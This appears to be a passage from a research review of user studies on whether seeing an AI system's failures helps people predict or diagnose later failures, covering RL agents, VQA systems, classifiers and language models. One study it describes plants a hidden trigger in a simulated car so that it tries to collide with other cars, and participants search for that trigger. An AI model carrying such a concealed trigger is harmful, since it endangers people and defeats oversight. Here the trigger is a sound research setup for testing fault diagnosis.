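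Narayan expected the group with wrong routes to predict best, but the groups did not differ significantly in either test (p = .53 and p = .87). None of the thesis's other five hypotheses was supported either. Both groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the third group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better memory, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .59), and only 8 of the 13 people who had explained their own answers returned.

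The study had too few people to detect a moderate benefit. Narayan estimates that it would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Even if the people who saw the wrong routes had done better, the study couldn't have shown that the routes alone were the reason, because those people also wrote explanations.

Narayan's method of choosing examples is still worth using. Narayan picked each one to match a common mistake, whereas a retrieval program picks the failure most similar to the current state. If most drivers wrongly blame the rain for a crash, showing them a crash on a dry road would correct more predictions than showing them another crash in the rain, even if the latter were more similar to the current state.

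The written explanations are also rare evidence of how people generalise from what they have seen. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about how much each feature would help or hinder the robot, and they generally predicted better than the others. Two mostly copied the demonstrations. The better predictors may just have been more able or more careful, but the difference also fits the fact that copying any single example gives little guidance once the layout changes.

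### What each study has in common with a failure example

Every study in the table differs from a direct test in at least one way.

| Study | How many examples | Failures or any behaviour | Similar to the state in the test | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Five, one at a time | Failures, in writing | No test state | Say whether they would delegate similar tasks |
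| Frost and colleagues | Ten videos | Any behaviour | Some of them, in one group | Recognise what the agent did next, or predict success or failure |
| Balali and colleagues | Many | Mostly failures, with reasons | Similar kinds of failure | Pick scenes where the robot might fail, then the reason and a fix |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Several altered states, plus a graph and text | Good and bad results | Similar to the state on display | Rate their trust, and predict performance |
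| Liu and colleagues | A diagram of up to 500 steps | Any behaviour, with failure probabilities | The diagram included the test state | Name the next action, or read off the probability |
| Solomon and colleagues | One pair of runs per round | Any behaviour | Same, random or chosen for contrast | Choose the better of two agents |
| Menkes and colleagues | Five episodes | Any behaviour | Not matched | Choose when to take over |
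| Narayan | One wrong route per practice question | Other people's mistakes | Not matched | Predict the robot's route |

Some other studies show people an agent's failures, or cases in which it would act differently, but ask them to explain its behaviour rather than predict whether it will succeed. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, each participant saw 18 failures and had to name the cause of each. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked 60 people which objects an agent paid attention to in a game.

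Frost and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest changes to become a direct test. Their participants already predicted success or failure from new starting points, and the agent's failures depended on where it started. Instead of the ten videos, researchers could show some participants one failure from a nearby starting point in the same room, and others one failure from a different room. They would also need more starting points from which the agent succeeds.

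## Do such examples help people find what is wrong with an agent?

Examples of an agent's behaviour can help people find what is wrong with it. In the two studies with the clearest benefit, though, people also saw pictures drawn by a program, and in one of those studies they saw no failures.

Finding a fault is a diagnosis task, in which a person says what is wrong with an agent or why a known failure happened. The person already knows, or has been told to assume, that something went wrong, whereas in a failure prediction test the outcome is still hidden. None of the studies below asked people to predict failures, so good results in them don't show that the participants could have predicted them.

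### Knowing the flaw without knowing when it matters

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player moves a ship from side to side and shoots at approaching aliens. They masked the part of the screen that contains the ship for one agent, so it never received the ship's position. After extra training, this agent's average score was almost the same as the normal agent's.

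Someone who worked out that this agent can't detect its own ship would have diagnosed it correctly, but would still have no reason to expect it to lose more often than the other agent. To predict its failures, they would need to know in which states being unable to detect its ship makes it lose.

A roughly correct diagnosis can also produce many false alarms. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a car that drove normally on a simulated four-lane motorway until it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen. It then tried to collide with other cars. Suppose a user concludes that the fault appears whenever another car is below, whatever the lane. If the car is in that position equally often in the first, second and third lanes, the user will catch every case of the fault, but two out of three warnings will be false.

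People can also predict well without a diagnosis, as some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment with line graphs seem to have done.

Olson and colleagues considered asking people to predict the agent's actions but decided against it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who predicted an agent's actions from explanations sometimes did worse than random guessing, because agents can succeed in ways that people find unintuitive.

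### One difference or many

The Space Invaders study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched each agent win a game. They then said which agent had a malfunction and which of four things it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

Next, they studied 20 screenshots from the same two games, ten for each agent. Each screenshot appeared beside a counterfactual example, here a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, and a picture that highlighted the differences. Finally, they saw a chart of their own judgements about what each agent paid attention to and answered the original questions again.

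Half the participants saw counterfactual examples generated by a neural network. The network builds a game image from a compressed version of the screenshot and the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. Training removes as much information about the agent's choice as possible from the compressed version, so changing the probabilities tends to alter only the things in the image linked to that choice.

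The other half saw real states. A program searched 25 million recorded steps for states in which the agent had acted differently than in the screenshot, and picked the one closest to it, measuring distance with the agent's own network.

| Number of people, out of 30 | Generated states: before | Generated states: after | Real states: before | Real states: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
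| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also named the flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Generated states helped a great deal. People shown real states did about as well as guessing, with 17 per cent identifying both the agent and the object, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. At one point the paper says that real states significantly helped people pick out the flawed agent, but by its own counts correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a change that was not statistically significant (p = .14). Wrong answers stayed at nine while "can't tell" rose from two to seven, so the real states seem to have confused people more than they misled them.

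A real neighbour can mislead people because many things change at once during play. By the time the agent acts differently, the aliens and bullets have moved, and usually the ship has too. The flawed agent's neighbours often showed the ship in a new place, so the agent seemed to have reacted to its own position. In the generated states for that agent, the ship never moved, and people could notice this over ten examples.

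When a user sees a failure beside a success, any one of the differences between them, or any combination, could explain the failure. If a crash and a safe stop differ in gap, speed and road surface, the user has seven explanations to choose from. In general, k differences leave 2^k − 1 possible explanations, so one difference leaves one and five leave 31.

A bigger collection of episodes might contain closer neighbours, but 25 million steps were not enough here. Some neighbours had an extra alien on the far side of the screen, and in others the game had restarted.

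The generated images were useful but imperfect. In a separate test, 30 people rated how real images looked on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the generated ones an average of 4.0 and actual screenshots 4.97. The network can also draw things that never happen. In a submarine game, it once drew two submarines when there is only ever one.

The groups in this comparison differed in more than closeness, because the two methods also chose the alternative action differently. The network illustrated the action that needed the biggest change to the state, while the search used the action with the closest match. Olson and colleagues did this to show each method at its best.

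### Whether the lesson carries over to the next failure

A stricter test is to remove the explanation and ask people about a new failure. Participants did well in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), which did not use this test. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) used it and found no benefit from the fuller of two explanations.

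In the first of these studies, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a small game world. The agents had trained in a version of the world that never changed, and the researchers then removed, moved or blocked one object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it by choosing from four objects and four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

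All participants saw a video of the failed run and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of a version of the scene in which the agent would have done the right thing.

Two learned simulators produced these images. The first, a world model, predicts which state will follow an action. Singh and colleagues trained the second on the same records in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state. If the user wanted the agent to fetch milk, the first model would predict the state after the agent had fetched it, and the second would work back to a state in which the agent would have chosen to fetch it.

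| What the researchers did | Right answers with the generated images (37 people) | Right answers without them (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The people in the right-hand column saw little more than a failure, yet they found the cause about four times as often as they would have by guessing. The exception was the object the agent didn't need, where only one of the 33 was right. People probably had little reason to suspect something that wasn't part of the recipe, and a failure example alone is likely to help least with flaws like this one.

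The generated images roughly doubled the success rate, but people could see them while answering, so much of the task was to compare two pictures and spot what was missing from one. Such images could be very useful to somebody who wants to get the agent working again, but this result doesn't show that people would understand the next failure without help.

ACTER, the program in the second study, explains a crash by changing the actions that led up to it, whereas RACCER, by the same researchers, looks at possible futures. ACTER takes the last five actions of a simulated motorway car, tries alternatives in the simulator, and keeps only those that would have avoided the crash in the same traffic. Among these, it favours sequences that change few actions, change them as late as possible, and still avoid a crash when the other cars behave differently. It found at least one such sequence for 89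 per cent of 247 crashes.

Sixty people studied ten crashes each. One group saw which earlier action the car should have changed and what to replace it with, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then looked at ten new crashes with no explanations and had to name the action to change and its replacement. A display error made one question unusable, leaving nine.

The group that had seen the replacements identified the right action 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.2 per cent for the other group. It supplied the right replacement 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 18.5 per cent for the other group. Yet people who had seen the replacements rated their explanations as significantly more useful and said they were more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, because people might rely on an agent they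 don't really understand.

The result does not show that studying crashes is useless, because both groups saw ten crashes and learned which action mattered in each. If participants were choosing among the five actions that ACTER examines, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so both groups may have learned something from the crashes. They may just as well have known it already from driving. Testing a third group that had seen no crashes would have shown which explanation was correct.

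Each explanation also applied to a single crash. It showed what would have prevented the crash in that traffic, but people had to work out for themselves what the agent tends to do wrong. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect this was too complex for people without technical experience, since they had to connect a chain of states and actions with the outcome.

### Letting people search for episodes

In all of these studies, researchers or a program chose the examples, but ASQ-IT lets users ask for them. Users fill in drop-down menus to say how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. ASQ-IT turns this into a logical formula and returns up to four matching clips from a library of recorded runs.

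Amitai and colleagues gave this system to eight graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Another five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when a lot is at stake. All 13 had to find out what made the car on the four-lane motorway start trying to collide.

The 13 participants first watched two clips that showed the trigger and the bad driving that followed, and suggested what the trigger might be. Six included the right answer, but five of those six also suggested something else. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing what people can diagnose from a couple of failures. However, the participants had just done a practice task in which they chose from four possible triggers for a different faulty agent, so they had a good idea of what an answer might look like.

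Participants then checked their suggestions with the system they had been given. Four of the eight who could search ended up with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. With so few people, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of searching about 32 per cent of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group had started ahead, with four of its five members suggesting the right trigger after the first two clips, but three of those four later abandoned it for a vaguer answer.

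People's methods are more informative than these scores. Those who could search looked for clips that might prove them wrong. One participant who suspected the right combination of lane and position asked for clips with another car below but in a different lane, then considered whether the lane alone was enough. Participants with HIGHLIGHTS watched more clips in this part of the study (47 on average, compared with 30) but couldn't choose what was in them. One said that even a hundred more would not help, because they needed a clip that could refute their idea.

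HIGHLIGHTS tended to show moments close to a crash, which did not always include the trigger. A failure example that starts too late would also miss the trigger. Searching through an agent's behavior takes effort, and Amitai and colleagues found it hard to get online workers to explore an agent at all, so ordinary users might not bother.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw | Who chose it | What they had to say | Could they see the examples while answering? |
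|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | States from games the agents won, each with a counterfactual example | A program | Which agent was flawed, and what it couldn't see | No, only a chart of their earlier judgements |
| Singh and colleagues | A failed run, with or without images of the world the agent needed | Researchers and a program | What had changed in the world | Yes |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Ten crashes, each with the action to change | A program | What would have prevented a different crash | No |
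| Amitai and colleagues | Two failures, then clips of any behaviour | The user or a program | What triggered the fault | Yes |

Three differences between the coffee and motorway studies could each explain why their results look contradictory. Singh and colleagues compared an explanation with none, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic compared a fuller explanation with a shorter one. One study tested people on the failure on the screen, and the other on a new failure. The coffee agents also each had one planted problem, while the motorway crashes needed different remedies.

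Being unable to look back at the examples can't be the whole reason, because the Space Invaders participants couldn't look back at theirs either. But they were still answering questions about the two agents they had just studied, and each agent had the same strengths and weaknesses in all ten screenshots. The simplest way to tell these explanations apart would be to give the coffee participants a fifth failure without any generated images.

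The earlier Space Invaders and ACTER studies used small agents, as did the two studies from 2025. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning agents as confined to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Researchers have begun to study how people diagnose faults in language-model agents, but these studies test debugging tools for developers. In *AgentStepper* (2026), three of five people with an interactive debugger found the bug in an agent that repairs software, compared with one person in the group without the debugger. The debugger showed each change the agent made to the code, so people could compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

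Researchers may not know the correct diagnosis of a real failure. The user study in *DiLLS* (2026) tested systems of several language-model agents and had no agreed set of correct diagnoses, so the researchers asked participants to point to evidence for each failure they found. Planting a flaw in an agent avoids this problem, but a single, well-defined flaw is probably easier to find than whatever is wrong with an agent in ordinary use.

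## What have studies of question-answering and classification systems found?

Researchers can test failure prediction more easily with a system that gives one answer per input than with an agent. A visual question-answering system receives a photo and a question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and replies "red". A classifier assigns a label to each input. Researchers can collect thousands of these cases, check each answer immediately, and show participants everything the system received. But an agent's failure may develop over dozens of actions, and the user may see only the first state.

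Several of the studies below measured how well people predict a system's answers or mistakes, but none showed people a single failure and then tested them on similar cases.

### People learned more from outcomes than from explanations

In *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues gave people two tasks involving a visual question-answering (VQA) system. In the failure prediction task, participants saw a photo and a question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. In the knowledge prediction task, a form of forward simulation, they predicted its exact answer. The system chose from 1,000 answers, and its choices followed patterns that people could learn. For instance, when asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the whole photo.

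Each of the 280 online workers did one task, with the same question repeated for 100 photos. Some workers got feedback after each prediction on the first 50 photos. In failure prediction they learned only whether the system had been right, and in knowledge prediction they learned its answer. The last 50 photos were the test, with no feedback for anyone.

| | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
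|---|---|---|
| Best simple guess | 58% (always "correct") | 31% (the system's most common answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback | 76% | 51% |

Workers who got feedback in the failure prediction task would have seen about 20 failures and 30 successes on average, all for the same question and with no reasons given. This is good evidence that people can learn to predict when a system will fail just by seeing its results, though it doesn't show how much they would learn from one failure.

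Some of the improvement may come from learning how often the system fails at a particular question. As with the programming tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, people who know this can score well without being able to tell which cases the system will fail on. We can't rule this out from the 58 per cent in the table, because it covers all seven questions together. The knowledge prediction result is stronger, because workers with feedback did much better than if they had always given the most common answer to their question.

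Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Another marked the parts of the photo and the words in the question that the system gave most weight. The third was a Grad-CAM heat map, which shows the regions of the photo that contributed most to the top answer. None significantly improved workers' predictions, whether workers saw the explanations throughout, only during training or only in the test. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

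They also trained programs to predict the failures, and the results suggest why the explanations didn't help. A program given the probabilities of all 1,000 answers was right 81 per cent of the time, but one given only the top five was right 61 per cent, so the bar chart contained little that anybody could have used. The heat maps were more informative. A program that used the question and general features of the photo was right 65 per cent of the time, and replacing those features with Grad-CAM's heat maps raised this to 73 per cent. People apparently couldn't extract that information by looking at the maps.

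### Why a similar study found that explanations helped

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found a different result with a similar task. Its 90 participants, in six groups of 15, predicted whether a system would answer questions about photos correctly, and saw the outcome after each prediction. One group had no explanations. The other groups each had a heat map, a heat map they could redraw to try to change the answer, a map that picked out whole objects, a set of labels and descriptions of the relevant objects, or all of these. Every group with explanations predicted better overall than the group without them. The improvement was statistically significant when the system was wrong (p < .0001) but not when it was right (p = .061).

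The choice of questions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study saw the same question 100 times, so they could learn a lot from earlier outcomes. Alipour and colleagues drew on 3,969 pairs of photos and questions, and left out counting and yes-or-no questions. People can learn less from earlier outcomes when each question is new, so a hint about the current case is more useful to them.

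Some of the explanations in the second study also included labels and descriptions that people had written for the photos. These can't account for the whole improvement, because the groups that saw only heat maps improved too. Participants had to rate each explanation before making a prediction, which probably made them look at it more carefully.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported one average for the system's right and wrong answers. If people got better at recognising its mistakes but worse at recognising its correct answers, that average would hide the improvement. Alipour and colleagues reported the two separately, but did not check whether people had become better at telling mistakes from correct answers or had only come to expect more mistakes. Expecting more mistakes could by itself raise overall accuracy if people had trusted the system too much at first.

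Like Solomon and colleagues, Alipour and colleagues seem to have counted every prediction as a separate observation (10,513 from 90 people), which would make their p-values too small. People without explanations made about 275 predictions each, compared with about 56 each in the group with every explanation. The extra practice should have helped the people without explanations, unless they got tired.

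When the system was wrong, participants who rated an explanation as more helpful tended to predict less accurately.

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people about types of question instead of single cases, which is closer to asking where a system's failure region lies. Forty people each watched a system answer 100 questions, and after every four they ranked how well it handled questions about actions, objects, attributes and counting. For the more accurate of two systems, the correlation between people's rankings and the true order reached 0.92 with heat maps and 0.61 without. For the other system, it reached 0.81 and 0.76, and the difference was not significant. The two groups without heat maps scored differently even though both systems had the same order of strengths. Each group had only ten people, so an unusually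 weak comparison group may partly explain the larger improvement.

### Expecting the system to give your own answer

People often predict a classifier's answer by working out what they would say themselves. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. They showed 631 participants 150 pictures each and asked which of two labels a classifier had chosen, without giving feedback. The classifier had mislabelled 100 of the 150 pictures, including a barn it labelled "flagpole". Anyone who always picked the true label would therefore have predicted the classifier's choice correctly for only 50 pictures.

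Many participants also saw four example pictures, two from each category. In some groups, a program chose these by Bayesian teaching, using a computer model of the learner to find examples that would lead it to the classifier's answer. The program scored each set of examples by

f = A / (A + B),

where A measures how well the new picture fits the examples of the classifier's label, and B how well it fits the examples of the other label. If the barn picture fits the flagpole examples four times as well as the barn examples, f is 4/5, or 0.8. The "helpful" sets all scored above 0.8, while the "random" sets were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier.

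| Correct predictions | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and saliency maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced belief projection. But people may have become more inclined to expect mistakes without getting much better at identifying them. If choosing the false label counts as predicting a mistake, these averages give a d′ of about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them. This is only a rough check, because results varied more among people who saw explanations, and an average can hide the fact that some people learned a lot.

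The overall improvement also depends on the unusually high share of mistakes. At the rates in the table, the explanations would lower people's accuracy if the classifier were wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. If it were wrong 10 per cent of the time, their accuracy would fall from about 80 to 75 per cent.

The examples don't seem to have caused the improvement in people's predictions of the classifier's mistakes. Across all the groups, people who saw examples did not predict significantly better than people who saw none. Helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. Saliency maps improved predictions of the classifier's mistakes but worsened predictions of its correct answers.

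The four pictures were ordinary members of each category, so this was not a test of failure examples. A picture of a barn that the classifier had labeled a flagpole would have contradicted people's assumption much more directly.

The more familiar the categories were, the less often people in the study predicted the classifier's mistakes. Users may therefore learn most from seeing a failure on a task that they find easy themselves.

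### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people when to let an AI answer for them in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Their method assumes that a person applies the lesson of an example to every case within some distance of it, and otherwise decides as they did before. A program builds the set of teaching examples by repeatedly adding the example and distance that would most reduce such a person's mistakes. In the version tested on people, the program used an example only with a distance within which every recorded case called for the same decision.

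The experiment had 150 online workers in three groups of 50. They read Wikipedia passages and either answered a question themselves or let an AI answer. The researchers simulated the AI to be always right about some of 11 topics and always wrong about the others.

The first group began with nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two similar questions, one on each side of the region's edge. They should leave one of these to the AI and answer the other themselves. They also saw ten words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote down a lesson they could consult during the test. The second group saw examples with highlighted words but no description of the region. The third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

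Half of the first group wrote correct lessons about the AI, for example that it was bad at a particular topic, compared with 14 of the 50 in the second group. Many of the others drew lessons that were too broad or too narrow. One person wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when its strength was questions about musicians.

Mozannar and colleagues scored final answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer. The average was 58.2 in the first group and 57.6 in the group without teaching, which had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Within the first group, people who wrote correct lessons averaged 62.8 and the rest averaged 53.5. The lessons didn't necessarily cause this difference, because careful readers may have been better at both writing lessons and answering questions.

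Even people who had learned the right lessons made little use of them when deciding whether to rely on the AI. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so someone who relied on it at random would score about 47% on the questions where they did so. People who had learned the right lessons scored 53.4% on the questions where they relied on the AI and 73.9% on those they chose to answer themselves.

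Simulations suggest that the teaching didn't help the real workers more partly because the program that chose their examples had no information about their habits or mistakes. Without teaching, a simulated learner was about 17 percentage points less accurate than one that always made the best choice between itself and the AI. Thirty examples cut the gap to about 6 points when the program had information about the learner's habits and mistakes, but only to about 15 points when it had neither and the learner also generalised unpredictably.

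These lessons resemble a failure paired with a success more than a single failure example. Telling people where a region ends seems to have helped them describe it, but half still described it incorrectly, even though each region was a topic with an everyday name.

### Examples can persuade people without teaching them

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared examples with rules. Volunteers without diabetes imagined that they had it, and a fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. Some people saw rules, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. Others saw two past situations similar to the present one, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the opposite advice had. A third group had no explanations.

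In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 pieces of advice, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved their predictions (p = .264). Rules helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice, and made them feel they understood the system better. But this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted (r = −.007). Several participants said it was hard to apply the explanations to new situations.

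A second experiment, with another 45 people, used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Participants first learned from feedback on 18 cases, then chose doses in 30 more while seeing the system's advice and any explanation. People who saw rules or examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw neither, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

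All the examples showed advice that had proved correct, so people may have taken them as a sign that the system was reliable. An example of bad advice might lead people to reject good advice as well as bad, but Van der Waa and colleagues did not test this.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) suggests that some explanations help only while people can see them. The study tested whether people could predict an AI's output on data about mushrooms and wine quality. It compared rules with weights, which show how much each feature counts. People with rules predicted significantly better when the rules were visible than when they were hidden, while people with weights did about equally well either way. Rules worked better than weights for mushrooms when the explanations were visible (78.7 per cent correct, compared with 65.6 per cent), but weights worked better for wine when the explanations were hidden.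 The study is a successor to the insulin experiments but not a replication, because it didn't include examples.

A user can keep a failure example on the screen while deciding whether to delegate a task, whereas someone who watches a crash before setting off has to remember it.

### From single answers to chains of actions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' training method would transfer easily to agents, with starting states in place of photos and questions. Belief projection may also occur with agents, because software agents sometimes fail at steps that people find trivial, such as choosing a date from a calendar, and a user who finds such a step easy may not think to check it.

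But a photo and a question contain everything the system will use, whereas an agent's first state doesn't show what it will encounter later. Small risks can also add up over many steps. If a task has 20 necessary steps and the agent gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task in only about 54 per cent of runs (0.97²⁰). A user asked about any single step should predict success, but that doesn't help much in predicting whether the agent will finish.

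Unlike a question-answering system that gives only one answer, an agent can also recover from mistakes, so a user who correctly predicts a wrong click may still be wrong about the outcome.

Researchers could test people's predictions at several points in the same run. People who predict well halfway through but badly at the start have learned to recognise a failure already under way. That could help them decide when to take over, but not whether to give the agent the task.

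## What do users of language-model systems conclude from a failure they see?

A person who sees a language-model system fail may conclude that it could fail at similar tasks, or that the whole system is unreliable. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, its user might check every date from then on or stop using the agent. Experiments have found signs of both reactions. They also suggest that people judge what a model can do partly by what they would find difficult themselves, which can be a poor guide to where it fails.

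Two of these experiments showed people a model's answer to one question, which was sometimes wrong, and then asked how likely the model was to answer another question correctly. No experiment with agents has come this close to the format of a failure example. But the models in these two experiments only answered questions, and the researchers did not choose the first question for its similarity to the second.

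### Which beliefs a wrong answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 test tasks, on subjects from law to mathematics. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged, so people don't take every failure as a sign that the model will fail on other questions.

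Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict, from the text of two questions, whether seeing a model's answer to the first would change people's beliefs about how it would do on the second. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46 per cent when the model had got the first question wrong and 32 per cent when it had got it right. Both figures may be too high because the program learned mostly from pairs that were likely to change beliefs, but the participants' own answers also showed that they reacted more to mistakes.

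The difficulty of a question also seems to matter. The program predicts that people may well change their minds about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question if it gets a basic question about colours wrong, but probably won't if it gets the colour question right.

That would be sensible with a person, but language models can get a hard question right and an easier or very similar one wrong. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a piece of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of football players' positions in one puzzle but not in a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

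A more capable model can therefore be worse for its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may use it for all their calculus problems, and will then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

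Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the program's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each answer by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure before relying on a model, it had the worst, 0.379. The best score was then 0.392, for the much smaller Alpaca.

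Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the gap between the two models is tiny. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so both scores mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. It is more worrying that people would have expected either model to succeed on most of the questions it failed.

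### Judging a model by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, attribute such mistakes to what they call performance anthropomorphism. People assume that an AI, like a student, has a level of ability, and that the questions they find hard are also hard for the AI. They therefore lower their estimate of its ability much more when it fails an easy question than when it fails a hard one.

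Suppose a teacher thinks that a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects the following results.

| Chance of a right answer | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 70% |
| Medium question | 80% | 45% |
| Hard question | 60% | 20% |

Before seeing any answers, the teacher should expect the student to get a medium question right 62.5 per cent of the time. If the student fails an easy question, the chance that they are strong falls from 50 per cent to 5/(5 + 30), or about 14 per cent, and the expected success rate on a medium question falls to 50 per cent. If the student fails a hard question instead, the chance that they are strong falls to 40/(40 + 80), or about 33 per cent, and the expected success rate on a medium question falls to about 57 per cent.

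Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether this reasoning works for ChatGPT, using 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people recruited online, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found a question. People could therefore learn no more about ChatGPT from its failure on an easy question than from its failure on a hard one.

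Of the 1,133 participants, 911 made predictions about ChatGPT and 222 about a randomly chosen person. Both groups lowered their estimates less after a failure on a hard question than after a failure on an easy one. The difficulty of the question had a stronger effect after a correct answer than after a wrong one.

On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80 per cent of the questions right, which was almost exactly correct. But their estimates barely predicted where it would fail. They explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in its results, compared with 39 per cent for those who made predictions about a person.

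Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that human difficulty is always a bad guide. It might work for other subjects or models, and relying on it could be reasonable for somebody who knows nothing else about the system. A user who has seen a failure example knows more than that, but may still judge by human difficulty. After watching an agent struggle with a date picker, they might conclude that it will also fail at spreadsheet formulas, which people find harder, even if it handles formulas well.

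Other research also suggests that people form a single impression of an AI's ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how beliefs about a system transfer from task to task. It concluded that people form overall expectations of the system, and that within a task they revise them only about half as much as the evidence justifies. If the evidence should lower someone's estimate of success from 80 to 60 per cent, they might lower it only to 70.

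Dreyfuss and Raux model how this could affect a firm with an easy task and a hard one. If the firm believes AI has a single level of ability, it will settle on using AI for both tasks or neither, even when using it for only one would be more profitable. The model predicts that such firms adopt AI too late and then use it for too much.

### What people pay for a tool after seeing it fail

If people judge an AI as they would a person, mistakes on easy tasks should put them off more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

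Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether it would be right, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction. The researchers varied by group whether the tool made one, three or five errors, and whether those errors were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

Participants then saw eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, earning 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote instructions for the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so their bids are a better measure of reliance than a questionnaire about trust, like the one in the Amidar study.

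| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

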